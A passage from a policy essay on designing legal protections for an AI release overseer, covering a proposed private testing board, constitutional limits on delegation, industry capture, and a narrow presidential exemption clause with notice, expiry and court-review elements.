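The table cannot be used to score the protections, because the governments differed so much. Hitler could defeat almost any legal protection, while the Bundesbank faced ministers who feared criticism in the newspapers. The cases suggest that a protection works better when the government has to ask the overseer for something. Central banks often have that advantage. An AI overseer would have it only if developers needed its approval before release, which the FRONTIER Act does not require.

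### Can a private board replace the lost independence?

Thomas accepts that any supervising agency will now follow the president. He argues that the private board can recover some of the independence that regulators lost in the FTC ruling, because the president cannot remove its governors. He is right about dismissal, and no other federal design protects against it as well.

The board would still depend on a supervisor that the president controls. The supervisor would approve every rule and the annual budget, hear appeals, and write its own rule if the board failed to respond adequately to a request. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, and require public comment, stated reasons and court review. The statute would also set a minimum levy to fund the body. These safeguards would slow a president and leave a public record. They would work best against a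 demand to change the rules, and much less well against an appeal over one model, where the supervisor could claim that the board had misread the test.

Congress cannot simply remove the supervisor's powers, because the Constitution limits how far it can hand public power to private parties. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the broker out of business. Blocking a laboratory from releasing its main product is a comparable power, so courts would probably want the government to have the final say on that too.

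The history of securities regulation also points towards more government control. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after self-regulation proved inadequate, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's power over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Frazier concludes that a private AI regulator would gradually become a federal one in all but name.

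How the first governors are chosen would also matter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, is nominally a private corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government, as both sides had agreed it was, and struck down its members' double protection from removal. Thomas avoids some of this risk by letting the supervisor veto governors but not appoint them. But he would have Congress name the first independent governors in the statute or set up a selection committee that includes the supervisor and political representatives. Either method could give a challenger grounds to argue that the governors are government officials.

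Procurement could weaken the board without a lawsuit. The industry governors would come from companies that want federal contracts, and no independent candidate could join without those governors' support. The Pentagon has already cut Anthropic off for keeping two limits on the use of its models. A president who threatened other developers in the same way might get a more agreeable board without removing any governors.

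The companies could also capture the board. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing with the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn of "composition drift", in which governors meant to represent the public acquire conflicts of interest. To counter capture, Thomas proposes an independent majority and a levy on companies that sell computing power instead of on developers. That dilutes each developer's influence, though Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

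Member companies also have some reason to want strict tests, because each wants the body to examine its rivals. That incentive would disappear in the scenario if they all expected a faster release.

A private board's findings would therefore be much harder to override than its refusal to allow a release. The president could get a model released over the board's objection, but would struggle to make the board announce that the model had passed. This would help only if the board had a legal right to publish its ratings without the supervisor's approval.

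Frazier would instead divide the work among several private testing bodies under different agencies, such as one for cyberattacks under the cybersecurity agency and one for biology under the health department. The government would still decide whether to punish a company or block a model. A president would then have to press several testers to change a finding, but would still control every official who could act on it.

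### A narrow exemption clause

A law that lets an overseer refuse a model should include a lawful way for the president to release it. Leaving one out looks stricter, but he would then search for another statute, much as the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Fable 5 in June. The FRONTIER Act's rules for stop orders are a good model because they limit a similar power that works in the opposite direction. A clause could have these elements:

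1. **Decision-maker.** Only the president can grant an exemption, and he must sign it himself.
2. **Written finding.** He identifies the model, the rival's capability and the harm that further delay would cause. He explains why giving the model only to approved defenders would not prevent that harm, and attaches the overseer's assessment unedited.
3. **Scope.** The exemption covers named users and purposes, and never allows a developer to publish the model's weights.
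4. **Expiry.** It lapses after 30 days. The president can renew it once, on new facts, and after that only Congress can extend it.
5. **Notice.** Congress receives the finding within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The public learns of the exemption and the model's rating on the first day.
6. **Court review.** The federal district court in Washington sets a timetable within ten days. The overseer, a state or an injured company can sue.
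7. **Continued testing.** The overseer keeps its access and goes on publishing ratings. A theft of the weights or a loss of control over the model ends the exemption at once.
8. **No other route.** No other federal law can authorise the release unless it refers expressly to this clause.

The three-day notice, the ten-day timetable, the ban on other routes and the requirement to state a factual basis come from the FRONTIER Act. The short expiry does not, since the bill lets the secretary renew a 90-day stop order any number of times. The Energy Department used a similar freedom to renew orders to keep the Michigan coal plant available long after its planned closure.

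In the scenario, the president could sign an exemption on the third day and give the model to power companies and the military's cyber defenders. With one renewal, the exemption would last until day 63, a week before the safeguards were due. If the Chinese model turned out to be weaker than he had claimed, he would have trouble finding new facts to justify the renewal.

Court review is the least reliable element. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals court did when it upheld one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A detailed finding gives judges something to check, as the reliability report did in the Michigan case. An agency head whom the president can fire is unlikely to sue him, so states and companies need the right to sue. They would still have to show that the exemption harmed them.

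The larger danger is that presidents would use the exemption routinely, as the Energy Department has used its emergency orders. A limit of 60 days per model would still let a president exempt every new model in turn, so the clause might also need an annual cap.

### The case for a political final word

Holding back a model during a confrontation with China is partly a decision about war and diplomacy. This is a reason for an exemption, though some people would object to any exemption because the point of an independent overseer is that a president cannot overrule it. Testers can estimate how often a model breaks into a power grid, but they have no special knowledge of whether China is bluffing, and voters cannot remove them if they are wrong. An overseer may also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an attack that uses a model it approved but seldom for an attack that a blocked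 model would have stopped. Marriner Eccles accepted a similar argument in 1942, when he put winning the war ahead of the Federal Reserve's control of interest rates.

OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not private companies, must decide the rules, and that the pace of AI development should not depend on any one laboratory. This is also a fair objection to Thomas's board, since nobody elects its governors.

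The argument for letting the elected government override an overseer is weaker when that means the president alone. Congress is elected too, and a law creating an overseer would be its considered judgement, made before anyone knew which company or president would find it inconvenient. Voters can punish a reckless exemption only after the release, and only if they hear about it. The president also controls the agencies that estimate how far ahead China is, so he could end up judging evidence his own administration produced.

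The clause therefore gives the president the final say on whether to accept the risk for 60 days, while the overseer determines how large the risk is. After that, Congress decides. The overseer would have less protection than the European Central Bank has, and a determined president could still misuse the clause. But the clause may also make a stronger law possible, because Trump has little reason to sign a bill that lets an overseer refuse a model if he can never overrule it, and Democrats do not have the votes to pass one without him.
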